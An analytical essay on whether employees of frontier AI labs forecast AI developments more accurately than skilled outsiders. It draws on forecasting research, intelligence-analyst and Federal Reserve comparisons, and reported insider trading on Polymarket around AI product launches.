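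The split also depends on which sources of difference the statistical model includes. The 2015 framework had no noise term and treated all differences between unbiased forecasts as differences in information. It combined forecasts from the same tournament better than methods that treated the differences as measurement error. The 2021 model includes both information differences and noise, and its estimate of the noise is large.

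Three other features of the BIN model would matter in a study of labs. It counts overconfidence as noise, so a well-informed engineer who exaggerates would appear noisy. It gives each group one level of information, which would hide differences in access among a lab's employees. It also assumes that outcomes are independent across questions. That was roughly true of a tournament about Ebola and bond yields, but one AI breakthrough could settle a dozen AI questions in the same direction.

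An older method works for a single forecaster. The Murphy decomposition, which Pohle (2020) generalises in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, splits the Brier score as follows:

$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution}$

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency of the event. Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

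The imagined engineer scored 0.288 on ten questions about whether projects would finish on time. Six did, so uncertainty is 0.24. The engineer's forecasts distinguished the better projects from the worse ones, giving a resolution of 0.030. But forecasts of 98% and 2% were far too confident, and the resulting miscalibration of 0.079 worsened the score by more than twice as much as resolution improved it. The resolution shows that the engineer knew something useful, but not whether that knowledge came from private documents or from a good understanding of how software projects go wrong.

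### Changing what people can see

To separate access from skill, researchers need to vary one while holding the other fixed. One way is to ask people joining a lab to forecast a set of questions shortly before their first day and update their forecasts a month later. Their forecasting skill and most of their domain expertise would hardly change in that month, but they would have seen a great deal of private information.

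The public also learns things in a month, so the new employees need a comparison group. The best one might be people who have accepted a job at the same lab but have not started. If the new employees' scores improved by 0.05 and the waiting group's by 0.02, access would account for about 0.03 of the improvement. Joining a company can also make people more optimistic about it, which would reduce the measured benefit of access. With enough questions, the BIN model could show this as a change in bias. The same comparison could be run in reverse with people who leave a lab, although their knowledge goes out of date only gradually.

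Another design gives outsiders the private information. A lab could write a confidential briefing on its unreleased models, internal results and release plans, and researchers could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of superforecasters. The other half would get a briefing of equal length based on public sources, so that both groups spent the same time reading about AI. Any systematic difference between the two groups' forecasts would come from the private information. If the superforecasters who received it then did as well as the lab's own staff, the staff's expertise and daily experience would seem to add little.

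Satopää and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. People predicted how computer players would behave in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Some participants saw about twice as many earlier rounds as the control group. Others saw as many rounds as the control group, but with some moves changed, either at random or only from cooperation to betrayal. The BIN model correctly detected the added information, noise and bias. Because the researchers assigned access at random, they knew where the extra information came from, which they could not know in the tournament.

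In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models such as GPT-5.4 to forecast scientific advances. On a sample of 500, each model answered first from memory, then with a web search limited to material from before a cutoff date, and then with an unrestricted search. They call the improvement from the first condition to the second the knowledge gap, and the difference between the second and the third the forecasting gap. Giving the models more of the earlier literature helped, but large errors remained.

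Poor judgment does not explain the whole forecasting gap, however, because an unrestricted search can find the published result, which even a perfect forecaster could not have known in advance. A study of lab staff should therefore compare briefed outsiders with insiders, who face the same uncertain future, rather than with a search that can find the outcome.

A briefing contains only what the lab chooses to write down, and leaves out what employees learn from using a model every day. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might make better subjects, but they are also experts, so researchers would have to compare them with equally expert evaluators who have no access to the lab.

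### Changing the questions

Researchers could also keep everyone's access to information the same and vary the questions. An Anthropic employee has private information about Anthropic, much less about OpenAI, and perhaps none about how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. The employee's forecasting skill should be similar in all three cases.

Imagine a study in which a lab's staff and a group of superforecasters answer 100 questions on each subject. All the numbers are invented.

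| Questions about | Lab staff | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The staff's own lab | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| A rival lab | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| AI in society | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The staff are better than the superforecasters by 0.07 on questions about their own lab. They are better by only 0.01 on questions about the rival lab, where they still have their domain expertise but much less private information. The difference of 0.06 is an estimate of how much private information improves their forecasts. The superforecasters are better on questions about AI in society, where neither private information nor technical expertise helps much.

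Questions about one lab might be harder than questions about the other. The study should therefore include staff from both labs, so that each question is about one group's own lab and the other group's rival. The estimate of how much inside information helps could still be too low if employees hear a lot from friends at rival labs, or if they are too optimistic about their own projects.

Researchers could also compare each group's average forecast. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. If the staff's advantage disappeared after averaging, it probably came more from steadier judgment than from access to private information. Averaging would not remove a mistake that everyone at a lab shares.

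### Do outsiders add anything?

Even if insiders score better, outsiders may know something that insiders have missed. An encompassing test looks for this by using both groups' forecasts to predict what happened. Economists have used it to compare central banks with private forecasters. In its simplest form it is a regression:

$y = a + b_I\,p_I + b_O\,p_O + e$

Here $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, $p_I$ and $p_O$ are the insiders' and outsiders' forecasts, and $e$ is the error. The coefficients $b_I$ and $b_O$ measure how much each forecast adds once the other is known. If $b_O$ is zero and $b_I$ is not, the insiders' forecasts encompass the outsiders', so someone who knows the insiders' forecasts can ignore the outsiders'.

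Suppose that the 100 own-lab questions in the invented study turned out like this.

| Staff said | Superforecasters said | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 30 | 27 |
| 82% | 34% | 20 | 14 |
| 18% | 66% | 20 | 6 |
| 18% | 34% | 30 | 3 |

Both groups are perfectly calibrated. The staff gave 50 events an 82% chance, for example, and 41 of them happened. The staff are much better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't, which is why they score 0.15 and the superforecasters 0.22. But when the staff said 82%, the event happened 90% of the time if the superforecasters leaned towards yes and only 70% of the time if they leaned towards no. The superforecasters had noticed something the staff had not, such as how often companies miss their deadlines.

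The regression gives about 0.94 for $b_I$ and 0.63 for $b_O$, so neither group's forecast encompasses the other's. When both groups lean towards yes, with forecasts of 82% and 66%, the best combined forecast is 90%. A simple average would be too cautious, because each group has evidence that the other lacks. For someone who can already see the staff's forecasts, the best combination improves the score only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.138.

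With 100 independent questions, the standard error of $b_O$ is about 0.24, so a value of 0.63 would probably not be due to chance. With 30 questions, the standard error would be about 0.43, which is too large to tell whether the superforecasters had added anything.

A large $b_I$ could reflect staff's expertise or better judgment as well as their access. Repeating the regression on questions about a rival lab would help separate these explanations, because the coefficient should fall if access matters. Researchers could also replace the outsiders with briefed superforecasters. If their forecasts encompassed the staff's, the facts in the briefing would be enough to explain the staff's advantage.

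### Has anyone done this with lab staff?

No published study appears to have used any of these designs to separate access from skill among frontier lab employees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Since June 2025, its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public has answered the same questions about AI, with rewards for accuracy. The first three surveys included 339 experts, 20 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

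So far the panel's published results compare the groups' beliefs but do not measure how accurate the lab staff are. Industry experts' forecasts seldom differed significantly from those of economists, policy experts and academic computer scientists. This is at most weak evidence that insiders' private information did not change their views much, because most of the panel's industry experts work outside the frontier labs, and many of the questions concern 2030 or 2040, when what a lab knows today may no longer matter.

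The lab staff who respond may also be unrepresentative. People at leading labs made up 18% of those Murphy and colleagues invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues give these respondents extra weight to compensate, but that helps only if they resemble the lab staff who declined. Employees with the most sensitive information may be the least willing to take part.

One of the panel's questions came close to a natural experiment. It asked about a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The benchmark measures how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that a model can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end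 of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Comparing the answers that Anthropic's staff gave before 8 May with those of staff at other labs would have given a rough idea of how much early access to the model helped, although Anthropic had already published its own test results. The institute did not publish separate figures for lab staff, and too few of them may have taken part for the comparison to be useful.

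Other surveys are further from answering this question. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people from the AI industry, along with economists, superforecasters and others, about growth and employment in 2030 and 2050, so no one can score their forecasts for years. The Forecasting Research Institute has already scored an earlier tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but domain experts don't necessarily have access to a lab.

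*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for different types of forecaster. Murphy and colleagues' panel could become one source of these records, but it asks only five or six questions a month. At that rate, asking 100 questions would take about a year and a half, and they would take longer to resolve. The panel also averages only four employees from each of the five companies, so comparing own-lab and rival-lab forecasts would require many more volunteers and many more questions about particular labs.

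## Do informed insiders beat skilled outsiders in other fields?

Intelligence agencies, central banks and companies also employ people who forecast using information the public lacks. Some of these forecasters have left long enough records for researchers to compare their accuracy with that of skilled outsiders. The insiders did not always win, and when they did, their advantage sometimes came from something other than secret facts.

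### Intelligence analysts against the Good Judgment Project

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament, who came from universities and elsewhere, had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to intercepts and other secret data. People often repeat the figure as evidence that superforecasters beat analysts with classified information, but the study they usually cite for it made a different comparison.

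Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the intelligence agencies' classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 for a contract that would pay $1 implies a probability of about 60%. The analysts traded in points instead of money. About 4,300 analysts made an estimated 190,000 forecasts between 2010, when the market opened, and 2020, when its funding ran out, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

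The comparison covered 139 questions that ran from the autumn of 2013 to the early summer of 2014, so the horizons were no longer than several months. The analysts could use classified material as well as public sources, while the project's forecasters had only public sources. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of about 0.23, and the project's best method scored about 0.15, which is 34.7% better. (The tournament normally added the squared errors for both answers to a yes-or-no question, which doubles the score, so it is safest to compare these two figures only with each other.)

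The project's best method was an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, which combined forecasts from regular forecasters and superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They acknowledge that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The project had no prediction market for superforecasters until the following year, when it found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and the algorithm. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler also point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column may have drawn on earlier results.

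### How much of the gap came from aggregation?

All Surveys Logit combined the latest forecasts from a selection of people, giving more weight to those with better records, more expertise or more promising results on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremising. Extremising makes sense when people have different evidence. If five people each hear a different piece of good news and each say 70%, someone who had heard all five would be more than 70% confident. One way to extremise is to square the odds, which turns 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into about 84% (odds of 49 to 9).

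The analysts had only a market, which doesn't do this. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviews the evidence and compares the project's other methods with the winning one.

| How the project combined its forecasts | Information | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its forecasters | Public | Notably worse |
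| Its own prediction market | Public | About the same |
| All Surveys Logit | Public | 34.7% better |

The project's forecasters had no classified information in any of these rows, so the differences between the rows came mostly from how the project collected and combined their forecasts. The fairest comparison is between the two markets, where the analysts' access to classified information gave them no visible advantage. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a remark consistent with this. The remark puts the project's lead over the classified market at 25% or 30%, and the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market at about the same.

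To separate the effect of access from that of aggregation, researchers would also need to run the algorithm on forecasts by analysts with classified access, which nobody appears to have done. Misha Yagudin, one of the reviewers, thinks it plausible that the algorithm would have improved the analysts' forecasts dramatically and narrowed the gap. Goldstein's team chose All Surveys Logit after seeing the results. This favours the project, but probably not by much, because several of the project's other methods were within 2% of the winner.

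The scoring may have favoured the project too. A question's score was the average of its daily Brier scores while it was open, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the chance of anything that could happen early. Suppose a question is open for two days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance on the second. The overall chance is 36%. But if the event happens on the first day, the first-day forecast makes up the whole score, and otherwise it makes up only half. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is therefore about 47%. The project rewarded its survey forecasters under this rule, as technicalities and colleagues note, while both markets used a different one. It's unclear how many forecasters noticed the incentive to exaggerate.

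Classified information may have helped the analysts even though the two markets tied, because the analysts may have been at a disadvantage in other ways. Few people can trade in a classified market, so its prices respond slowly to what each trader knows. Intelligence analysts also tend to be specialists, and they could choose which questions to answer. In a reply to the review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, wondered whether some were forecasting outside their specialties for fun, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble. Ruhl also mentioned experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better. An analyst who does this could forecast worse after reading a classified report than before.

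The value of secret information also depends on what it is about. An intercepted phone call may reveal what a minister intends to do next month, but the minister can still change their mind. OpenAI's staff were in a much better position in the autumn of 2022, when they could measure GPT-4's score on a test and only had to guess whether the company would publish it in time. Most of the tournament's questions were about events that no one had yet decided, and there even excellent access may add little to careful reading of the news.

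### Analysts' reports against their colleagues' market

Most analysts' main job was to write reports, and trading in a market was a sideline. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports covered more than 30 regions, and each gave the consensus of several agencies' leading experts on its subject. Stastny and Lehner turned each forecast into a question and put it to the same classified prediction market.

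The reports seldom contained numbers. An analyst might write that the agencies "assess with moderate confidence" that a country will be at greater risk of violence. To score such phrases, Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and state the probability each one implied. These five also gave their own probabilities before and after reading. The questions usually stayed open for several months to a year, and the five normally answered within the first month, so the forecasts being compared were made well before the outcome.

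The market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on average, and those the readers inferred from the reports were off by 0.416. This suggests that the agencies already had better forecasts available than the ones in their most careful reports. Both groups had access to classified information, so the difference is weak evidence about how insiders compare with outsiders.

The market did have fresher news, because its questions were posted at least 13 days, and usually more than a month, after the reports were published. But Stastny and Lehner found that the market's lead was 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days and only 0.017 for delays of more than 50, whereas an advantage from fresher news should have grown with the delay. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, the forecasts' error fell only to 0.394. Newer information therefore seems to explain at most a small part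 of the market's lead.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows what probabilities the reports' authors had in mind. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argues that the readers were largely substituting their own opinions. He also calculated how accurate the readers' own forecasts were. Readers who forecast better themselves also attributed much better forecasts to the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of Brier scores across the five readers.

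| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading it | 0.194 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading it | 0.150 |

Before reading the report, individual analysts did about as well as the whole market. After reading it, they may have done slightly better than the market, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

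None of these scores is impressive. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, according to Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures, so forecasting 18% every time would have scored about 0.15. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, but forecasting 25% every time would have done almost as well. The analysts knew a great deal about each country and still expected far too many events to happen. When the readers took a report to imply a probability of between 40% and 60%, the event happened only 9% of the time. Mandel links this to a tendency to neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen).

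Reports may overstate dangers partly because they are meant to warn. The people who wrote them also had little reason to care about Brier scores. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies made so little use of the market. One interviewee estimated that its output appeared in only 10 to 20 finished reports. Most interviewees mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as the lack of any professional reward for using the market, and most said officials had little interest in probabilities. Many analysts also reportedly fear that explicit probabilities would count against them in performance reviews.

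The reports did contain something useful, however. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the forecast that the report seemed to imply. One reader, for example, started at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and ended at 25%. Of these 37 changes, 32 were improvements. When readers moved towards the report's forecast, they improved in only 72 of 153 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that an insider's account of what drives events can be more useful than the insider's conclusion.

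### The Federal Reserve's staff against private forecasters

Central bank economists are a better test of whether insiders can be accurate, because forecasting is a large part of their job. Before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates, Federal Reserve (Fed) staff forecast inflation and economic output in a document called the Green Book. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, used them to test whether the Fed knew more about inflation than private forecasters did.

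The working-paper version of their study, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), compares Green Book forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with private forecasts from the firm DRI and two surveys of professional forecasters. The forecasts cover periods from the current quarter to more than a year ahead. Private forecasters sell their predictions, so they have a financial incentive to be accurate.

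Romer and Romer used an encompassing test of the form

$E_{it} = a + b\,C_{it} + e_{it}$

Here $E_{it}$ is the private forecaster's error, meaning actual inflation minus the private forecast made in month $t$ for $i$ quarters ahead. $C_{it}$ is the Fed's forecast minus the private one, $a$ is a constant, and $e_{it}$ is the part of the error that the equation leaves unexplained. If we ignore the constant, which was usually close to zero, the best prediction of inflation is

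$\text{private forecast} + b \times (\text{Fed forecast} - \text{private forecast})$

Suppose private forecasters expected inflation of 4% and the Fed expected 5%. If $b$ were 0, the Fed's forecast would add nothing and the best prediction would be 4%. If $b$ were 0.5, the best prediction would be 4.5%. If $b$ were 1, the best prediction would be 5%, and anyone who knew the Fed's forecast could ignore the private one.

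For quarters after the current one, Romer and Romer's estimates of $b$ were typically between 1 and 1.5. The result held for all three private sources and at almost every horizon, and they found that the Fed had an equally large advantage in forecasting output. Private forecasters would have done best to discard their own forecasts and copy the Fed's, if they could have seen them.

Private forecasters could see what the Fed did, though. Romer and Romer estimated that when the Fed raised its target interest rate by one percentage point, its staff's inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above the private ones. Private forecasters then raised their own inflation forecasts by between 0.1 and 0.2 points. They seem to have inferred from the rate rise that the Fed had worrying information about inflation, and to have reacted slightly less than they should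 have. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the Fed's forecasts were better, since many of the estimates were only marginally significant.

### Did the Fed have better data or better analysis?

Most of the statistics the Fed's staff used were public. Romer and Romer therefore credited the Fed's success to the large number of people it assigned to forecasting. If they were right, the Fed's private information was mainly analysis that outsiders could have done with enough money. The staff may also have had more conventional inside knowledge of how much inflation the committee was likely to tolerate and what it would probably do with interest rates.

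D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, used later forecasts to judge between these explanations. The Fed became much more open in the 1990s. It began to announce interest rate changes explicitly in 1994, and over the following years it started to publish its target rate and its view of the economy after each meeting. It had also persuaded the public that it would keep inflation low. These changes should have shrunk the staff's advantage if it came from knowing the committee's intentions, but not if it came from having more analysts.

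D'Agostino and Whelan compared the Fed's Green Book forecasts with a survey of private forecasters in two periods, 1974 to 1991 and 1992 to 2001. The Fed's inflation forecasts for three and four quarters ahead added a lot to the private ones in the first period but nothing significant in the second. The change was even greater for output a year ahead. In the second period, growth tended to be lower than the private forecasts alone suggested when the Fed's growth forecast was higher than theirs.

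The Fed kept its advantage in forecasting current-quarter inflation and at least some of its advantage in forecasting current-quarter output. A large staff is most useful for these short-range forecasts, because its specialists can track monthly statistics for each sector of the economy and allow for one-off events such as a strike, a storm or a change in a state's sales tax. D'Agostino and Whelan conclude that staff numbers probably explain the short-range advantage, and that inside knowledge of policy may explain much of the longer-range advantage that disappeared. Whelan had worked on the Fed's price forecasts himself.

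Openness may explain the change, but so may the fact that inflation had become harder to predict. About 84% of an unusual movement in inflation carried over from one quarter to the next in the earlier period, compared with only 32% in the later one. After four quarters, half of the original movement would have remained in the earlier period and only about 1% in the later one. Nobody can have much of an advantage in forecasting something that is close to random. After 1991, even the average rate of past growth predicted output better than the Fed or the private forecasters did at every horizon beyond the current quarter. Forecast errors did shrink, but only because the economy had become calmer.

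Studies disagree about how the Fed's advantage changes with the forecast horizon. Hubert (2014), in *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance*, compared the methods and data of earlier studies and extended the period they covered. Hubert also found that the Fed was better at forecasting inflation but not output, and that its lead seemed to be shrinking. But Hubert found that the Fed's advantage on inflation was greater at longer horizons, whereas D'Agostino and Whelan found that after 1991 it survived only at very short ones. The Fed's record therefore does not establish that inside information always loses value as the horizon grows. Knowing an institution's plans may even be most useful several quarters ahead, because its actions take time to have an effect.

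The Fed's advantage was also uneven over time. According to *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions*, its lead in forecasting real activity before 1992 came from recessions. Outside recessions, the lead disappears, and in some cases private forecasters did better. A comparison limited to years of steady growth would have shown no Fed advantage in forecasting output and missed the periods when the staff's forecasts were most valuable.

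### Company managers against stock analysts

A company's managers can see its orders, costs and plans. Outside stock analysts cannot, but they study many companies and the economy as a whole. Both groups forecast the company's annual earnings per share (its profit for the year divided by the number of shares). Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012) compared these forecasts in *Do Managers Always Know Better?* and found that whether managers or analysts are more accurate depends on what drives the company's profits.

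Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved closely with the wider economy, such as national output or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when the result depended on their own decisions that outsiders would have found hard to anticipate. They had this advantage when a company had unusually large inventories or spare capacity, or was making a loss. A manager with a warehouse full of unsold goods knows whether the company is about to cut prices or write off the stock, and either choice affects reported profit.

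Hutton, Lee and Shu found no evidence that analysts understood an industry's prospects better than the managers of a single company in it, even though analysts often specialise in one industry. The analysts' advantage was confined to understanding the economy as a whole.

An invented example shows how managers can forecast better than analysts for one company and worse for another. Suppose a manager's earnings forecast is typically off by 10 cents a share because of surprises inside the company and by 30 cents because of surprises in the economy. An analyst's forecast is off by 25 cents and 20 cents, respectively. If the two kinds of error are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The manager's total error is then $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2}$, or about 32 cents, and the analyst's is about the same.

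Now suppose an airline is twice as sensitive to the economy, and a software company half as sensitive. The last column of the table shows the error of someone who combines the manager's view of the company with the analyst's view of the economy.

| Company | Manager's typical error | Analyst's typical error | Best parts of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average company | 32 cents | 32 cents | 22 cents |
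| Airline | 61 cents | 47 cents | 41 cents |
| Software company | 18 cents | 27 cents | 14 cents |

The manager knows more than the analyst about all three companies, but for the airline this knowledge matters less than the price of fuel. The combined forecast is best in every case, but making it requires knowing how each forecaster arrived at a total. A manager who says only that the airline will earn $2 a share has mixed good information about the airline with a mediocre guess about the economy, and the analyst cannot separate the two.

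Managers may also have reasons not to say what they believe. A low earnings forecast is easier to beat, while a high one may support the share price. The public forecast, which is all an outside observer sees, can therefore be less accurate than the manager's private opinion. Private economic forecasters and the staff who write the Green Book have less reason to distort their forecasts, because their clients and colleagues act on them.

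### How a frontier lab compares

Lab employees resemble managers on questions about their own company. They can know about an unreleased model or a delayed training run, just as a manager knows about a full warehouse. Hutton, Lee and Shu's results suggest that this knowledge should help most when the outcome depends on the lab's own choices, such as when to release a model. It should help much less in forecasting AI's effect on employment or what Congress will do, where a lab employee is more like the airline's manager forecasting the price of oil.

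Labs also resemble the Fed because their leaders decide some of what outsiders are trying to predict. An employee who has heard the leadership argue about a release has the sort of knowledge the Fed's staff had about the interest-rate committee. If D'Agostino and Whelan are right about the 1990s, this kind of advantage can shrink quickly when an institution explains its plans. A lab that announced its release schedule and kept to it would remove much of its staff's advantage in predicting release dates, even if it published nothing about how its models work.

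Secrecy creates some of the same problems in labs as in intelligence agencies. Few people can see the evidence, so few can correct a misreading of it, and those who can may give it too much weight because it is secret. A lab employee who has just watched an unreleased model do something remarkable could easily forget how often impressive demonstrations have led to disappointing products. The intelligence reports had a similar fault. Their writers knew the details of each case but paid too little attention to how rarely such events happen.

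Lab employees' incentives are closer to those of managers and intelligence analysts than to those of professional forecasters. Few lab employees lose money or clients when a forecast is wrong. Many own shares in their company, and their public statements about AI can attract investors and recruits or help persuade governments to act. Some speak publicly mainly to warn people. These motives can bias forecasts in different directions, so lab staff do not necessarily exaggerate.

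Technical knowledge may matter more for forecasting AI than for forecasting world politics. Technicalities and colleagues suggest that forecasting emerging abilities or the results of larger training runs takes some understanding of machine learning, and that it might be better to recruit competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting than to rely on generalists. They gave this only a 40% chance of being right. Many such practitioners work outside the frontier labs, so even if the suggestion is right, it is more an argument for expertise than for access to private information.

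Labs differ most from the other cases in how many questions there are to forecast and how quickly they are settled. The Fed's staff predicted the same few quantities before every meeting, typically eight times a year in the 1980s, and soon learned how far off they had been. D'Agostino and Whelan's later period alone contained 40 quarters. A lab that released three major models a year would need more than 13 years to produce 40 results, and by then the benchmarks in use at the start would be long obsolete. Lab employees therefore get much less regular feedback to help them correct a habitual error, and outsiders have far fewer results to measure it with.

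Even those few results might mislead. The Fed's advantage on output came from recessions, and the nearest equivalent in AI may be a sudden breakthrough such as the development of reasoning models. Insiders could look no better than outsiders if the record covered only ordinary releases, and far better than they usually are if it included one breakthrough. Economists needed several recessions to notice the Fed's pattern, and they could do so because the Fed writes down its forecasts and releases them five years later. No frontier lab is known to do the same with its internal forecasts.

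## How quickly does a head start lose its value?

Lab insiders have their greatest advantage on questions that resolve within days, because they may already know the answer. Someone who has seen the launch schedule can be nearly certain that a product will come out on Thursday, while an outsider has to guess. Prediction markets on AI companies show signs of such knowledge, but only on questions that resolve soon. Estimating how fast the advantage fades over months and years requires a model.

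### Bets just before a launch

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the firing in an internal message. Wired, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, called the firing the first confirmed case of a large technology company dismissing someone over such trades. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets.

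Polymarket's trades appear on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so outsiders can search them for suspicious patterns. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors such as each account's age, trading history and bet sizes. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Other suspicious bets concerned the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new account bet that Altman would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

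Similarly, in December 2025 a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported.

Most documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket involve questions like this, which ask whether something will happen by a given date. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) puts the share at 87.5%, although that figure is based on only eight episodes, from the inventory that Nechepurenko (2026) compiled for *ForesightFlow*. Someone who knows the date can profit from such questions. If traders put the chance of a launch by Friday at 20%, a buyer who knows the launch is coming gets back about five times the stake.

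That buyer does not need to know how good the product is or anything else about AI. Knowledge of a launch date also loses its value quickly, because companies change their plans. If there is a 10% chance each month that a lab will move a launch date, the date an employee hears today has a 90% chance of still being correct after one month, 53% after six months and 28% after a year.

### Why winning bets cannot measure insiders' accuracy

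People noticed these bets largely because they won. Counting them therefore says little about how accurate insiders are on average.

The same problem affects much larger studies. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened all Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of an account with a market on five signals: two measures of bet size, profitability, timing before the event, and consistency of bet direction. The 210,718 suspicious pairings had a win rate of 69.9%, and Mitts and Ofir estimate anomalous profits of about $143 million. The win rate was far above the chance level in their statistical test, but they cannot rule out that some of the patterns are coincidences. Profitability was also one of the signals, so winning made a bet more likely to count as suspicious.

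A research group called ACDC selects on success even more directly. Its *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* defines a suspected insider as someone who bets on few topics and wins more than 75% of their long shots, meaning bets of over $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that 152 of the 556 accounts that fitted this profile did especially well in military markets, with an average win rate of 97.2%. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found that only 14% of all long shots on Polymarket won. The gap is large, but the 556 accounts were selected for winning most of their long shots.

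Luck alone can produce perfect records. Suppose 1,000 people with no private information each make three independent bets, each with a 35% chance of winning. About 43 will win all three. Anyone who looked only at those 43 would see a 100% win rate and might conclude that they had inside sources.

Selection also hides insiders who were wrong. An OpenAI employee who bet on a launch that the company then postponed would be hard to tell apart from any other losing bettor. Measuring insiders' accuracy would require a list of all their bets.

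Trading records are more informative about how narrow private information tends to be. Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 1,950 as candidates for trading on non-public information, according to *Information Leakage at Population Scale*. *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that these accounts moved prices faster than skilled traders did, but that their activity centred on isolated events. This is what one would expect if an insider knows one fact very well, while a skilled forecaster does somewhat better than average on many questions.

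### Prosecutions and new rules

In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using confidential data about Google searches to bet on Polymarket. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. One bet was that the singer D4vd would be the year's most-searched person, when Polymarket's prices implied a probability close to zero. According to ABC News's *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026), Google said that all its employees could use the tool that contained the data. If so, a very large number of employees could have looked up an outcome that outside traders considered almost impossible.

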